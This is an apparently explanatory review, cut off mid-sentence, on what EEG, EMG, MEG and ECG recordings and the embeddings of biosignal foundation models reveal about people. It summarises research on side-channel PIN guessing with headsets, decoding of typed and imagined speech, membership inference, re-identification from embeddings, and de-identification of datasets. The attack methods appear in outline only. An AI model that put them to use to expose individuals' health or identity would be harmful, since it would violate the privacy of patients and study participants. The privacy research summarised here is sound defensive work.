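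The evidence for dementia comes from much smaller groups. One widely used public dataset has EEGs from 36 people with Alzheimer's disease and 29 healthy people. A 2023 program told the two groups apart with 83% accuracy when its developers tested it on each person after training it on all the others. Calling everyone ill would have been right 55% of the time, so the program did detect a real difference between the groups. But results from 65 people at a single clinic cannot show how well it would work on the general public, where many older people have other illnesses or take drugs that alter the EEG.

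Recordings can reveal a condition that the people who collected them weren't looking for. IEEE Spectrum describes an experiment in which Abdul Serwadda and Richard Matovu of Texas Tech University trained a classifier to detect alcoholism from the EEG features that two login systems use to recognise their users. It identified 25% of the alcoholics in an old medical dataset, but the article gives no false-alarm rate, so we can't easily judge that result. The classifier was also trained to detect a long-term condition, not whether someone was drunk at the time. Still, the experiment shows that features chosen to identify people can also carry information about their health.

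### Sleep, stress and emotion

Programs recognise sleep stages better than any other temporary state. U-Sleep, published in 2021, used recordings from 15,660 people in 16 clinical studies and identified the stages about as well as human experts, including in patient groups absent from its training data. Random guessing among the five stages would be right 20% of the time.

Results for other states are weaker and come from far fewer people:

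- **Sleepiness.** A program that detected drowsiness from the EEG of 11 people in a driving simulator was right 78% of the time about a driver it had not been trained on, against 50% for guessing.
- **Stress.** Using heart, sweat, breathing and other body signals from 15 volunteers, researchers in 2018 detected laboratory stress in new people with 93% accuracy. Always answering "not stressed" would have been right about 70% of the time.
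- **Emotion.** In a well-known experiment, 15 people watched film clips chosen to make them feel positive, neutral or negative. A standard classifier trained on the other 14 people picked the right category 57% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Adapting the classifier with unlabelled recordings from the new person raised this to 76%.

Newer programs have improved on some of these figures, often using data from the same few volunteers. The gap between sleep and emotion results more from how the labels are defined than from the size of the datasets. Technicians define a sleep stage largely by what the EEG looks like, and neurologists define many seizures the same way, so the labels are bound to match the signal. Emotion labels come from outside the recording. In the film experiment, they recorded what each clip was supposed to make people feel. A viewer who was bored by the sad clip was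 still labeled sad, so a program that correctly classified the viewer as bored would have been marked wrong.

The same state can also produce different signals in different people. A heart rate of 90 may be normal for one person and a sign of alarm in another. A company that records the same customer every night can learn that customer's usual pattern, which an outsider with a single archived recording cannot do. Results from testing a model on people it has no earlier recordings of may therefore understate what a device maker can infer about a regular user.

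### What muscles give away

An EMG wristband can reveal what the hands are doing, though it reveals little about mood. In 2025 Meta's researchers published results for a band trained on recordings from thousands of people. New users could write about 21 words a minute by moving their fingers as if holding a pen, without calibrating the band first. It also recognised pinches, swipes and other small gestures.

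Ordinary typing is harder to read. For a dataset released in 2024, Meta recorded 108 people typing with a band on each wrist. A program trained on 100 of them got more than half the characters wrong for the other eight. After its developers adapted it to each person's typing and added a language model, the error fell to about 7%. The privacy risk is therefore greatest for a regular user whose band already has examples of their typing. Such a band could in principle pick up text typed on a different device, including messages or passwords, though there is no known case of anyone doing this.

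EMG also carries medical information. Doctors use it to diagnose diseases of the nerves and muscles, including amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually destroys the nerve cells that control movement. But they usually insert a needle into the muscle and often stimulate the nerve, while a band on the skin records less detail from fewer muscles. A band could plausibly pick up a tremor, since the resting tremor of Parkinson's disease repeats four to six times a second, but there is little evidence that a consumer wristband could diagnose motor disease in the general public.

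### The 2012 headset experiments

The idea that a consumer headset could reveal private information goes back to *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Martinovic, Davies and colleagues, 2012). At the time, the makers of two popular headsets ran app stores, and any app could read the raw EEG and choose what appeared on the screen. The researchers asked whether a malicious app could use this access to learn private facts about the user.

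Researchers used the P300, a rise in voltage about 300 milliseconds after someone sees something that stands out or means something to them. They tested 28 computer science students with a gaming headset, showing them pictures or numbers and ranking the possible answers by the response to each.

The program's first guess was right about 20% of the time for the first digit of a PIN, against 10% by chance, and almost 60% of the time for month of birth, against 8%. It picked the right home area for 30% of the students, but only after they had helped by counting how often their own area lit up. It failed to identify a student's bank from its logo because the students recognised all of the logos.

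Martinovic and colleagues also measured how much uncertainty the attack removed. With K equally likely answers, an attacker starts with log₂ K bits of uncertainty, and if H bits remain after the attack, the relative reduction is

r = 1 − H / log₂ K.

Their best-known figure is a reduction of roughly 15% to 40% in the attacker's uncertainty. For a choice among ten digits, that uncertainty starts at 3.3 bits. A 15% reduction is about equivalent to narrowing the choice to seven equally likely digits, and a 40% reduction to four.

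The conditions favoured the attack. The students knew that the experiment concerned privacy, tried to stay relaxed because blinking disturbs the signal, and used PINs made up for the experiment. The paper describes them as partly cooperating. *Side-Channel Attacks Against the Human Brain*, a follow-up by Lange, Massart and colleagues, confirmed that an attacker could probably recover part of a PIN but found it difficult to recover all of it. In both papers, the person is looking at a screen the attacker controls. An archived recording of someone asleep, or resting with closed eyes, contains no responses to such a screen.

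### Typed and heard words

Researchers have since moved from choosing among a few answers to decoding whole sentences. Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, recorded the brain activity of 35 volunteers while they typed short Spanish sentences they had just memorised. The program, Brain2Qwerty, predicts each letter from half a second of the recording around the keystroke, then corrects its predictions using the rest of the sentence and a language model.

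With EEG, the program got 67% of characters wrong and its output rarely made sense. With MEG, it got 32% wrong. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) gives 29% for the journal version.

The brain signal accounts for only part of this. A simple classifier working from a single instant of EEG picked the right key 16% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing, and with MEG it reached 22%. The language model then corrects many of the errors. One volunteer mistyped every word of a sentence, and Brain2Qwerty still produced the sentence perfectly. The program decoded what people were typing rather than what they were thinking about, and its wrong guesses tended to be close to the right key on the keyboard, which suggests that it relied mostly on signals from finger movements.

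In June 2026 Meta's team announced a second version of its brain-to-text AI. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports a word error rate of 39% for nine volunteers, who each spent ten hours in the scanner. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the sentence. The best participant's rate was 22%, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*.

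Decoding accuracy was still rising with the largest amount of data available, and pooling recordings from several people also improved it. *Text Without Typing* reports that the median participant's word error was 66.5% with a system trained on that person alone and 47.8% with one trained on all nine participants. This supports the argument for pooling recordings, but it also means that pooling makes decoding more powerful.

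None of this works in secret yet. The Next Web (2026) describes an MEG scanner as a helmet-like machine. It normally stands in a magnetically shielded room, and a person has to sit still in it for hours. EEG headsets are cheap and portable, but decoding typed text from their recordings mostly failed.

Decoding the words someone hears or reads takes less effort from the person. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues trained a network on recordings of 723 people. In the best dataset, the network ranked the right word in its top ten out of 250 candidates 37% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing. It needed fine-tuning for each new person. Its sentences could match the tone of the original but get the content wrong. For example, "Sherlock Holmes sat up with a whistle" became "Sherlock Holmes stretched up on the wall".

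A later paper from Oxford showed that much of the method's advantage came from something other than the brain. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, noticed that the network receives a three-second window starting at each word, and that neighbouring windows overlap. If the second window starts d samples after the first, then

xᵢ[n + d] = xᵢ₊₁[n]

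wherever the two overlap. A network that sees both can find d by lining them up, and d is roughly the length of the word. Since "the" is much shorter than most words, its length alone makes it a good guess.

To test this, they replaced the brain recordings with an artificial signal unrelated to the words. The network chose the right word out of 50 in 22.0% of cases, almost the same as the 22.3% it reached with real MEG. When it decoded each real window separately, accuracy fell to 9.5%, still well above the 2% expected from guessing. So the recordings contain information about heard words, but less than the earlier results implied.

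Removing the shortcut also led to a better decoder. With a language model and five recordings of each word, it reached a word error rate of 36.6% on sentences drawn from a 92-word vocabulary, compared with 65.6% from a single recording. It still needed the start time of each word and the number of words as input. *Technical Report MEG2text* (2026) works on a similar benchmark, in which a program ranks 50 candidates for a word whose start time is known. An eavesdropper who knows exactly when each word began usually already has the audio, so has little need for the brain recording.

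### Inner speech

The fear that these signals expose the mind is mostly about words a person thinks but does not say, and the evidence that sensors outside the skull can decode such words is weak. Maghsoudi and Shamma (2026), in *Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping*, recorded 17 trained musicians as they imagined two memorised melodies and two memorised passages from a poem in time with a visual metronome. A program identified which of the four a person was imagining 30% of the time, too close to the 25% expected from guessing to count as above chance. Converting the imagined responses into predicted listening responses raised this to 34%, which was above chance. The same classifier reached 72% when people heard the pieces. The program was tested on people whose recordings were not used to train it, which is rare in this field, and it could also pick out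 imagined words from a list of 76 better than chance.

Implants do far better. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people who had lost most or all of their speech through ALS or a stroke. Surgeons had placed tiny electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech movements, so that a computer could turn attempted speech into text. The researchers found that imagined words produced similar but weaker patterns of brain activity than attempted words did.

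Three of the four participants then imagined whole sentences while a decoder decoded them in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. With 125,000 words, two of them had rates between 26% and 54%. These decoders were trained on up to an hour of each person's imagined sentences and on earlier recordings of their attempted speech.

The participants had agreed to imagine those sentences, which is different from private thought, so the researchers also tried tasks in which nobody told participants to use inner speech. One woman memorised a sequence of three arrows, and a program identified their directions better than chance, apparently because she was repeating them to herself. It could not do so when she memorised a drawing of lines instead. Two other participants counted coloured shapes, and the numbers the program decoded tended to rise as they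 counted.

When the researchers asked people to think about something open-ended, such as a favourite quotation from a film, the output was mostly gibberish. A recording can reveal fragments of inner speech when someone is rehearsing words, but the researchers did not turn anyone's free train of thought into intelligible sentences. Some thinking may not involve words.

Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. For devices that decode attempted speech, they trained the decoder to treat imagined sentences as silence. This blocked the imagined sentences without making the decoding of attempted speech less accurate, although they tested it only on stored recordings. For devices meant to decode inner speech, they added an imagined keyword that unlocks the decoder. In live tests with one participant, the system was 98.75% accurate at detecting whether she had used the keyword.

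These safeguards control what the device outputs but not what it records, so someone with the raw signal could train another decoder without them. In the same study, a decoder trained only on attempted speech could read some imagined speech. The safeguards protect a user from embarrassing leaks during a conversation, but protecting the user from the company that stores the signal requires limits on storage and access.

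Implants are also becoming easier to set up. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), two paralysed people typed by attempting finger movements, after as few as 30 calibration sentences. *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* (Myle) describes a trial in which the company's implant was used to turn a patient's imagined words into speech, in the voice the patient had before falling ill. For recordings made outside the skull, *MEG-XL* uses pretraining to cut the data needed from each new person from about 50 hours to one. Long calibration may therefore not remain much of an obstacle.

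| What the program decoded | Sensor | Result | Tested on new people? | What it needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed sentences | EEG | 67% of characters wrong | No | Skilled typists, known keystroke times |
| Typed sentences (second version) | MEG | 39% of words wrong | No | Ten hours in a scanner per person |
| Heard words | MEG | 9.5% right (guessing: 2%) | No | Known word times, about 80 hours from one person |
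| Imagined melodies and poems | MEG | 34% right (guessing: 25%) | Yes | Musicians who memorised the pieces |
| Imagined sentences, 50 words | Implant | 14% to 33% of words wrong | No | Surgery, the person's own training data |

The only test on new people gave the weakest result relative to guessing. For now, an EEG in a public archive does not expose a person's mind, though a recording from an implant partly can while the person silently rehearses words.

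### When the inference is wrong

An inaccurate program can still do harm. Suppose an insurer applies an EEG test for dementia to 1,000 customers, 20 of whom have the disease. If the test correctly classifies 83% of people with dementia and 83% of people without it, it would flag about 17 of the 20 who are ill and about 167 of the 980 who are well. Only 9% of the flagged customers would have dementia, but everyone flagged might face higher premiums. The accuracy figure comes from the small Alzheimer's study, and the other numbers are invented.

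A mistaken score about someone's drinking may be harder for them to dispute than a rumour, because they cannot read the recording it came from. A false claim about emotion is even harder to disprove, because no blood test or scan can establish what someone felt at a particular time.

Language models add another kind of error, because they turn a poor signal into plausible words. Better language models make these errors harder to notice. With EEG, Brain2Qwerty turned a typed sentence about challenges into one that mentioned jealousy. A reader who took the output for a transcript would think the volunteer had mentioned jealousy.

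Inferring a health condition from a recording can harm people whether the inference is right or wrong. A more accurate program wrongly labels fewer people, but it also exposes more of those who have the condition.

### Heart rate, gaze and voice

Much of what people fear from brain data is already possible with other signals. Martinovic and colleagues noted in 2012 that game consoles could track heartbeat, voice, gaze and movement to infer a player's state. According to reviews published around 2020, researchers have tried to use eye tracking and voice recordings to infer traits including age, sex, mood, personality and signs of mental illness, and have also tried to detect sleepiness and intoxication from voice. In 2023 researchers used a week of wrist movement data from about 100,000 people in the UK Biobank to identify some who would be diagnosed with Parkinson's disease up to seven years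 later.

In a 2024 article in *Neuron*, Patrick Magee, Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany, who also co-wrote the paper by Hanley and colleagues, argued that protection should cover all of these signals when someone uses them to infer a mental state. The results for traits and passing states support this argument. The ECG network predicted sex more accurately than the EEG network did, and the stress experiment needed no brain recording. Microphones and cameras are also cheaper than headsets, work from a distance and are already in most homes.

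People can stop talking or look away, at least for a while, but they have much less control over their heartbeat or the electrical activity of their brain. A microphone captures only what a person says aloud, whereas researchers have used brain implants to decode words that a person only imagined. Nobody has decoded anything comparable from heart rate or gaze.

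## What does a trained model reveal about the people in its data?

A developer can keep recordings private but still release a model trained on them, or share only embeddings computed from them. Both can leak information. The model's weights can carry information only about the people in the training data. An embedding carries information about the person recorded, even if the developer trained the model on other people's data.

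Suppose a hospital runs Maria Keller's EEG through a downloaded model and sends the embedding to a contractor. The embedding may reveal something about her, even though the model's developer never had her EEG. If the hospital had also put her EEG in an archive that the developer used for training, the model's weights might retain some information from it.

### Four kinds of leak

| Leak | What the attacker learns | What the attacker must hold |
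|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Her waveform, or something close to it | Her embedding, and other people's recordings to run through the same model |
| Membership inference | Whether her data helped to train the model | A recording of her, and access to the model's output |
| Identification against a reference set | Whose embedding it is | An unnamed embedding, and named embeddings of the candidates |
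| Attribute inference | A trait or state, such as her sleep stage | Her embedding, and labelled embeddings from other people |

*How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, a study of models for genetic sequences, describes a common way to attempt reconstruction. As *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) explains, the attacker trains a second network to undo the first. If M turns a recording x into an embedding, the attacker looks for a network A that minimises

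R(x, A(M(x))),

where R measures how far the rebuilt recording is from the original. The attacker can practise on their own recordings and then apply A to Maria Keller's embedding.

Someone who accurately reconstructed a person's waveform from an embedding could use it for anything the original allows, including matching it to her name and looking for signs of epilepsy. But an embedding can reveal sensitive information even if nobody can reconstruct the waveform from it. An embedding that consisted only of her probability of having epilepsy would be one example. Membership inference tests can also miss this risk. If a model was trained without her data, a test would correctly find that her data was not used, but her embedding from that model could still show whether she was asleep.

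### What EEG embeddings keep

The most detailed audit of these leaks in EEG models is *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, which Jianwei Tai of Anhui University published in June 2026. Tai tested three foundation models, BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT, mainly on public recordings of 20 people. The audited attributes are spectral features (the strength of the signal at each frequency), not diagnoses.

Tai trained a decoder g to predict the true features A of a window from its embedding E, and defined leakage as

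L = corr(A, g(E)) − max corr(A, g(C)),

where the maximum is over a set of fake embeddings C, the negative controls. Some controls were random numbers. Others were real embeddings shuffled so that each belonged to the wrong window. If the correlation were 0.42 with the real embeddings and 0.02 with the best control, the leakage would be 0.40. The correlation ignores the average spectrum, so a decoder gets no credit for knowing what a typical EEG looks like.

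In a subject-disjoint test, Tai trained the decoder on 13 of the 20 people and tested it on the other seven, repeating this with five random splits. The table compares the results with those from an easier test, in which the decoder had trained on other windows from the same people.

| Model and recordings | People | Leakage, same people | Leakage, new people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOT, movement tasks | 20 | 0.75 | 0.40 (0.31 to 0.49) |
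| LaBraM, movement tasks | 20 | 0.49 | 0.28 (0.17 to 0.39) |
| EEGPT, movement tasks | 20 | 0.55 | 0.39 (0.28 to 0.49) |
| LaBraM, children's clinical EEG | 23 | 0.60 | 0.42 (0.37 to 0.46) |
| LaBraM, sleep | 13 | 0.48 | 0.45 (0.39 to 0.51) |

For BIOT, about half of the leakage disappeared with new people, but almost none disappeared in the sleep recordings. The intervals come from redividing the same few people, so they show how stable the result is within each group but can't establish that it holds for the whole population.

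As expected, the embeddings keep spectral features, since sleep staging and many other EEG tasks depend on the strength of particular frequencies. The finding matters because some developers may treat an embedding as de-identified just because it isn't a waveform.

Tai ran one test of a more meaningful attribute, sleep stage. A simple classifier trained on LaBraM's embeddings of sleep recordings from eight people identified the sleep stage of five others correctly 70% of the time, compared with 50% for always choosing the most common stage. It did worse on the rarer stages, so its score fell to 51% when every stage counted equally, compared with 20% for guessing. Telling whether someone was asleep or awake was much easier, with a score of 91%, compared with 50% for guessing.

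Tai did not try to reconstruct any waveform. The audit's "raw-copy" check only compared neighbouring raw windows to look for near-duplicates in the dataset. It found none, which rules out one trivial explanation for the leakage but doesn't show that reconstruction would fail. Each window contained 32,000 measurements, and an embedding usually has a few hundred numbers, so an exact copy is unlikely. Whether a determined attacker could recover a rough version remains untested for these models.

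### One decoder for several models

Tai also asked whether a decoder made for one model works on another. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a decoder to predict spectral features from the embeddings of one model, say BIOT.
2. Run the same windows through a second model, say LaBraM, and fit a linear "bridge" that converts LaBraM's embeddings into BIOT's.
3. Take LaBraM embeddings of new people, send them across the bridge and apply the BIOT decoder.

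This worked in all six directions between the three models. Average leakage ranged from 0.24 to 0.44, and the lowest 95% confidence bound was 0.081. The models differ in design and training data, but they evidently store some of the same information in forms that a simple conversion can match.

The practical danger is limited. To build the bridge, an attacker needs embeddings of the same windows from both models. Anyone who can run LaBraM on their own recordings can train a LaBraM decoder directly, without the bridge. The bridge would mainly help an attacker who had obtained paired embeddings but not the recordings behind them. The result is more useful as a warning to developers that switching models is unlikely to remove the leak.

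Tai supports the experiment with a theorem about the overlap β between the features that two models expose, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means complete overlap. In the simplest case, with a perfect bridge and no noise, it says that

L ≥ √β − ρ,

where ρ is the most that the controls can score. The paper then uses the measured leakage to calculate a minimum overlap for each pair of models, with values from 0.008 to 0.198. However, rearranging the inequality gives β ≤ (L + ρ)², which is a maximum. The evidence for shared information is therefore the measured transfer, not the theorem.

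### Putting names to embeddings

An attacker could often identify people from the same embeddings. Tai gave the attacker reference embeddings labeled by person for all 20 people, then matched each new embedding to the person whose reference was closest. The match was correct 95% of the time for BIOT, 76% for LaBraM and 47% for EEGPT, compared with 5% for guessing.

These conditions favour the attacker because the reference and test windows came from the same run of the experiment. The match could therefore rely partly on the position of the electrodes that day, a problem that also affects the matching of raw signals. In a separate analysis of BIOT, leaving a gap in time between the two sets of windows lowered the rate from 92% to 82%. In the sleep recordings, matching LaBraM's embeddings identified the right person among 13 only 20% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. The sleep embeddings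 still revealed the sleep stage of people the classifier had never been trained on, so a developer who tested only for identification might have wrongly considered them fairly safe.

*When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) tested whether a model's embeddings can identify people across separate days. The July 2026 experiment used SEED-IV, a dataset in which 15 people watched emotional film clips in three sessions. Bindra trained a small network on the first two sessions to recognise four emotions, then trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the same sessions to identify the person from the network's embeddings. In the third session, the probe identified the right person in 48% of windows, compared with 6.7% expected by chance.

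Three other kinds of classifier also scored far above chance, at 35% to 43%. When Bindra shuffled the names before training the probes, all four fell to about 6.7%, so the result was not produced by the classifiers themselves. The network had been trained to recognise emotions, not to distinguish people.

The experiment is limited. It used a small emotion network rather than a foundation model, and the input was 310 summary values per window (one for each of five frequency bands at 62 electrodes) rather than raw EEG. Bindra ran the experiment from only three random starting points and calls the evidence directional, because three runs are too few for a conventional significance test. The network had also trained on the same 15 people. A company that trains a model on its regular customers would be in a similar position, but a stranger's embedding might be harder to match.

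Work on larger models suggests that they encode identity prominently. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured how much of the variation between embeddings depended on who the person was. For LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE, the share was 13 to 89 times as large as in a comparison with random numbers. Fine-tuning increased the share in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, including by 32 to 63 percentage points on a stress dataset. A hospital or company that fine-tunes a model for a harmless-looking task may therefore produce embeddings that make people easier to identify than the original ones did.

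Identification also depends on the strength of the attacker's program. When the researchers removed the information that a linear classifier used to recognise people, its accuracy fell to chance, but a nonlinear classifier could still recover part of the identity. An attacker may not need much data either, since *DEFT* (2026) found that one-second windows revealed information about identity, while longer samples gave better results on the intended task. It also found that how easily people could be identified varied with the model and dataset, which fits the wide range in Tai's results.

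### Was this person in the training data?

Membership inference relies on the possibility that a model behaves slightly differently on data it was trained on, for example by filling in a hidden patch more accurately. An attacker measures this difference on recordings of people known to be inside or outside the training set, chooses a threshold, and tests the target.

Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.50 is chance and 1.00 is perfect.

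Tai's membership tests gave AUCs between 0.50 and 0.70, but they covered only the small classifier that Tai trained on top of each frozen model. They cannot show whether someone could detect a patient in the much larger pretraining data, which is what matters to the people in an archive. To test that, researchers would have to retrain the foundation models with and without particular people's data.

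Tai combined the tests into a score for deciding whether to release embeddings. The score is the spectral leakage minus the amount by which the membership test's AUC exceeds 0.50. It was positive in all eight settings, and Tai concludes that a developer should block the release in all of them. This is a reasonable reminder that a weak membership result doesn't make embeddings safe. But subtracting an AUC from a correlation can't show which leak would do more harm, and Tai says the score doesn't measure harm.

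In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could tell whose recordings were used in pretraining. They trained four ECG models on each of five public datasets in turn. Two were contrastive, meaning they learned to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same window of signal. The other two learned by filling in hidden parts of the signal. The attacker averaged a person's embeddings and measured the distance from that average to those of the five nearest people already known to be in the training data.

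| Training data | AUC, contrastive models | AUC, gap-filling models |
|---|---|---|
| Long wearable recordings (BUTQDB) | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.75 and 0.61 |
| Heart failure patients (CHFDB) | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.71 and 0.55 |
| Long clinical recordings (LTDB) | 0.75 and 0.68 | 0.52 and 0.51 |
| Arrhythmia patients (MIT-BIH) | 0.68 and 0.66 | 0.55 and 0.54 |
| Patients with high blood pressure (SHAREE) | 0.69 and 0.68 | 0.58 and 0.52 |

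The perfect scores came from two small groups. The attack was much weaker in SHAREE, by far the largest dataset. Withholding the embeddings would not always have helped, because for one gap-filling model trained on BUTQDB, the reconstruction error alone gave an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 from the embeddings.

These figures probably do not measure membership alone. The non-members came from other datasets, with different patients, equipment and original sampling rates (128 to 1,000 Hz). Converting all the recordings to 250 Hz can leave traces that a network detects. A perfect score may therefore mean that the attack identified the recording equipment rather than the people. A cleaner test would compare members with patients from the same hospital whose recordings the researchers had left out of training.

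Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that learning which hospital contributed data is a privacy risk in itself. That is true if the attacker has an ECG of unknown origin. An attacker who already knows which hospital it came from learns much less.

The groups were also very small. In the three datasets with the fewest people, many detection rates were simple fractions such as a third, a half or two thirds, which suggests that each rate was based on only a few test subjects. The researchers set the threshold to allow 1% false alarms, but a rate that low can't be checked with so few people.

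An attack that performs weakly on average can still expose some individuals. At that threshold, an attack on one contrastive model trained on SHAREE identified 26% of the model's members, although the AUC was only 0.69. If those rates held in a hypothetical test of 1,000 people, 50 of whom were in the training data, the attacker would correctly flag 13 members and wrongly flag about 10 other people. The attacker would miss the other 37 members, but more than half of the people flagged would be members.

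### Memory or general knowledge?

A correct prediction about a patient does not prove that a model has memorised that patient's record. A model that predicts tuberculosis from weight loss and a cough may have learned that these symptoms are associated with the disease. If it correctly predicts tuberculosis from only high blood pressure and knee pain, and the patient's record was in the training data, memorisation is a more likely explanation.

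*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) presents six tests and applies them to EHRMamba2, a model trained on sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results from the hospital database MIMIC-IV. These data are not biosignals, but the tests show how researchers can distinguish what a model has memorized from its general knowledge.

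The researchers gave the model part of a patient's record, with codes directly related to a sensitive diagnosis removed, and had it generate possible continuations. They counted a positive prediction if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

The model leaked more when the attacker already knew more about a patient. Given only basic details such as age, it made no positive predictions for infectious disease, substance abuse or mental health. With the first 50 codes of each record, it made 202 positive predictions for mental health. Of these, 72% were right, but they covered only 11% of the patients who had a mental health diagnosis.

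To check whether a prediction depended on memory, the researchers changed only the patient's age in the record. If a small change had made the diagnosis disappear, the prediction would probably have come from one person's memorized record. In the two cases they describe in detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the model made similar predictions for people of similar ages, which suggests that it had learned a general pattern. Other cases were harder to judge. For a 48-year-old with a history of falls, alcohol abuse appeared in 31% of the continuations without any clear reason in the record, so the researchers flagged the case for further checks.

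A membership test on 10,000 samples found no statistically significant difference between patients inside and outside the training data. Classifiers used to predict sensitive diagnoses from the embeddings also performed close to chance. But from records of the same length, the model's continuations ranked patients with a sensitive diagnosis above patients without one 72% to 75% of the time, so the classifiers may have missed information that the model could use.

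Nobody knows whether brain foundation models memorise recordings in a way that outsiders could exploit. Hanley and colleagues suggest two possible attacks, neither of which has been demonstrated. An attacker might supply a distinctive fragment of someone's EEG and have the model complete it, or might question a model trained on both brain data and text about a person's rare illness.

Pretraining already involves filling gaps in EEG, so an attacker could try giving the model part of a recording and having it complete the rest. To show that the model had memorised Maria Keller's EEG, researchers would need to find that it completes her recording better than those of similar patients left out of training. A plausible completion would not be enough, since many people's brain waves are regular enough to predict for a short time. An attacker who must supply most of the recording to recover the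 rest gains little, because the part they already have may reveal just as much.

### The headband company

In the best-known scenario for this kind of leak, from Hanley and colleagues, a headband company trains a model on public archives of recordings from epilepsy patients and on its own customers' recordings. The question is whether the company could find out that one of its customers once took part in an epilepsy study.

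Emotiv has already trained a model on both the Temple archive and its customers' data, and companies that sell headsets with user accounts can link recordings to names. Researchers have demonstrated membership inference on brain-imaging models and on EEG classifiers for brain-computer interfaces. But Hanley and colleagues state that nobody has demonstrated it on a brain foundation model, and there is no known case of a company learning about a customer's illness this way.

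Membership inference would also be a poor tool for this company. If Maria Keller bought its headband, the training data would include both her home recordings and her old hospital EEG, and a positive result would not show which of the two the model had learned from. Even an outsider would learn little about her health from a positive result if the model was trained on hundreds of datasets, because these would include healthy volunteers as well as patients. The outsider would learn far more if the developer had trained the model only on people with epilepsy.

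Because the company holds the archive, it could take a more direct route and compare her headband recordings with the archived ones, either as raw signals or as embeddings, then read the diagnosis from the matching entry. This is the linkage attack again, and the trained model would help only by producing the embeddings. The recordings would be years apart and from different headsets, both of which make EEG matching much less accurate. Bindra's result covers separate sessions but not separate devices.

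The company could also look for signs of epilepsy in her new recordings without using the archive. It could do this even with customers who had never joined a study.

Hanley and colleagues warn that such inferences could lead to discrimination in jobs, insurance or credit. The legal cases they cite concern automated hiring software, not membership inference. These cases show that employers may act on automated judgements, but not that anyone has used a brain model in this way. The risk could continue after a customer leaves, because some companies' terms let them keep brain data after a user deletes the account, and a buyer of that data could attempt the match years later with a better model.

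## Can recordings be shared without exposing the people in them?

A hospital that wants to share Maria Keller's EEG can protect her by deleting details from the file, altering the signal, training a model without letting the recording leave the building, or limiting who may use it. Each of these reduces some risks, but in the trials so far, no defence has stopped every kind of attack while keeping a recording useful for general purposes such as pretraining.

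### What remains after the names are gone

Before sharing an EEG, hospitals usually delete the patient's name and number and remove or shift the dates. Some of these details are inside the recording file. An EDF file, a common format for EEG and sleep recordings, starts with a header whose 80-character patient field often contains a name, sex and date of birth. Other fields give the start time and sometimes codes for the technician and the equipment. Technicians also type notes during a recording, and a program that only blanks the header will miss any names in those notes.

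The shared file still contains the waveform. *What your brain activity says about you* (Scanlon, Pelzer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 studies that used machine learning to detect disorders in EEG recorded during sleep or rest. The studies covered 36 disorders, and those of resting people used less than five minutes of signal on average. Average accuracy was 86% for resting EEG and 90% for sleep EEG, but these averages use only the best result from each study, and most of the sleep studies did not receive the reviewers' top quality rating.

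A shared dataset usually comes with a table describing the participants. Kibsgaard, Jwa and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging*, checked such tables in six datasets on OpenNeuro, one of them an EEG study. This invented example shows the problem they were looking for:

| Code | Sex | Age | Site | Diagnosis | Safer version of sex, age and site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
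| P-0168 | F | 52 | North | None | F, 50–59 |
| P-0170 | F | 55 | South | Epilepsy | F, 50–59 |
| P-0172 | F | 58 | South | Epilepsy | F, 50–59 |
| P-0175 | M | 61 | North | None | M, 60–69 |
| P-0176 | M | 64 | South | None | M, 60–69 |
| P-0181 | M | 67 | South | Epilepsy | M, 60–69 |

A neighbour who knows that Maria Keller is 58 and took part can find her row and read her diagnosis. The safer version groups the ages and drops the site, so her details match those of two other women. A table is k-anonymous if every person in it shares their combination of details with at least k − 1 others, so k rises from 1 to 3 here.

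That isn't enough if everyone in a group has the same diagnosis. A second measure, l-diversity, counts the different diagnoses within each group, and here it is 2. The neighbour can no longer be sure of Maria Keller's diagnosis, but a guess of epilepsy would still be right two times out of three. If the table still listed the site, the woman from the North hospital would be unique again.

Kibsgaard and colleagues checked an EEG study of 54 light and heavy drinkers. Only one was a 25-year-old woman, so anyone who knew her age and that she had taken part could learn that she had reported a drinking problem. Adding a little noise to the ages would fix this. In another study, of 464 adults, removing height reduced the number of unique rows from 350 to 159. Age, race, income and location caused most of the risk.

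The researchers judged the risk to be low in all six datasets. They also found other datasets on OpenNeuro that could have been used to identify participants, and these have since been changed. Their check covers only the table, so someone with a named recording of Maria Keller could still compare it with the EEGs of the three women in her group.

### Why the attacker must be allowed to adapt

Altering the waveform is harder than editing a table, because the patterns that identify a person overlap with those that make the recording useful. A weak test can also make a defence look much better than it is. Fuhrmeister, Pelzer and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Privacy and Utility*, showed this with sleep recordings from 35 people. They trained a network to rewrite each recording by minimising

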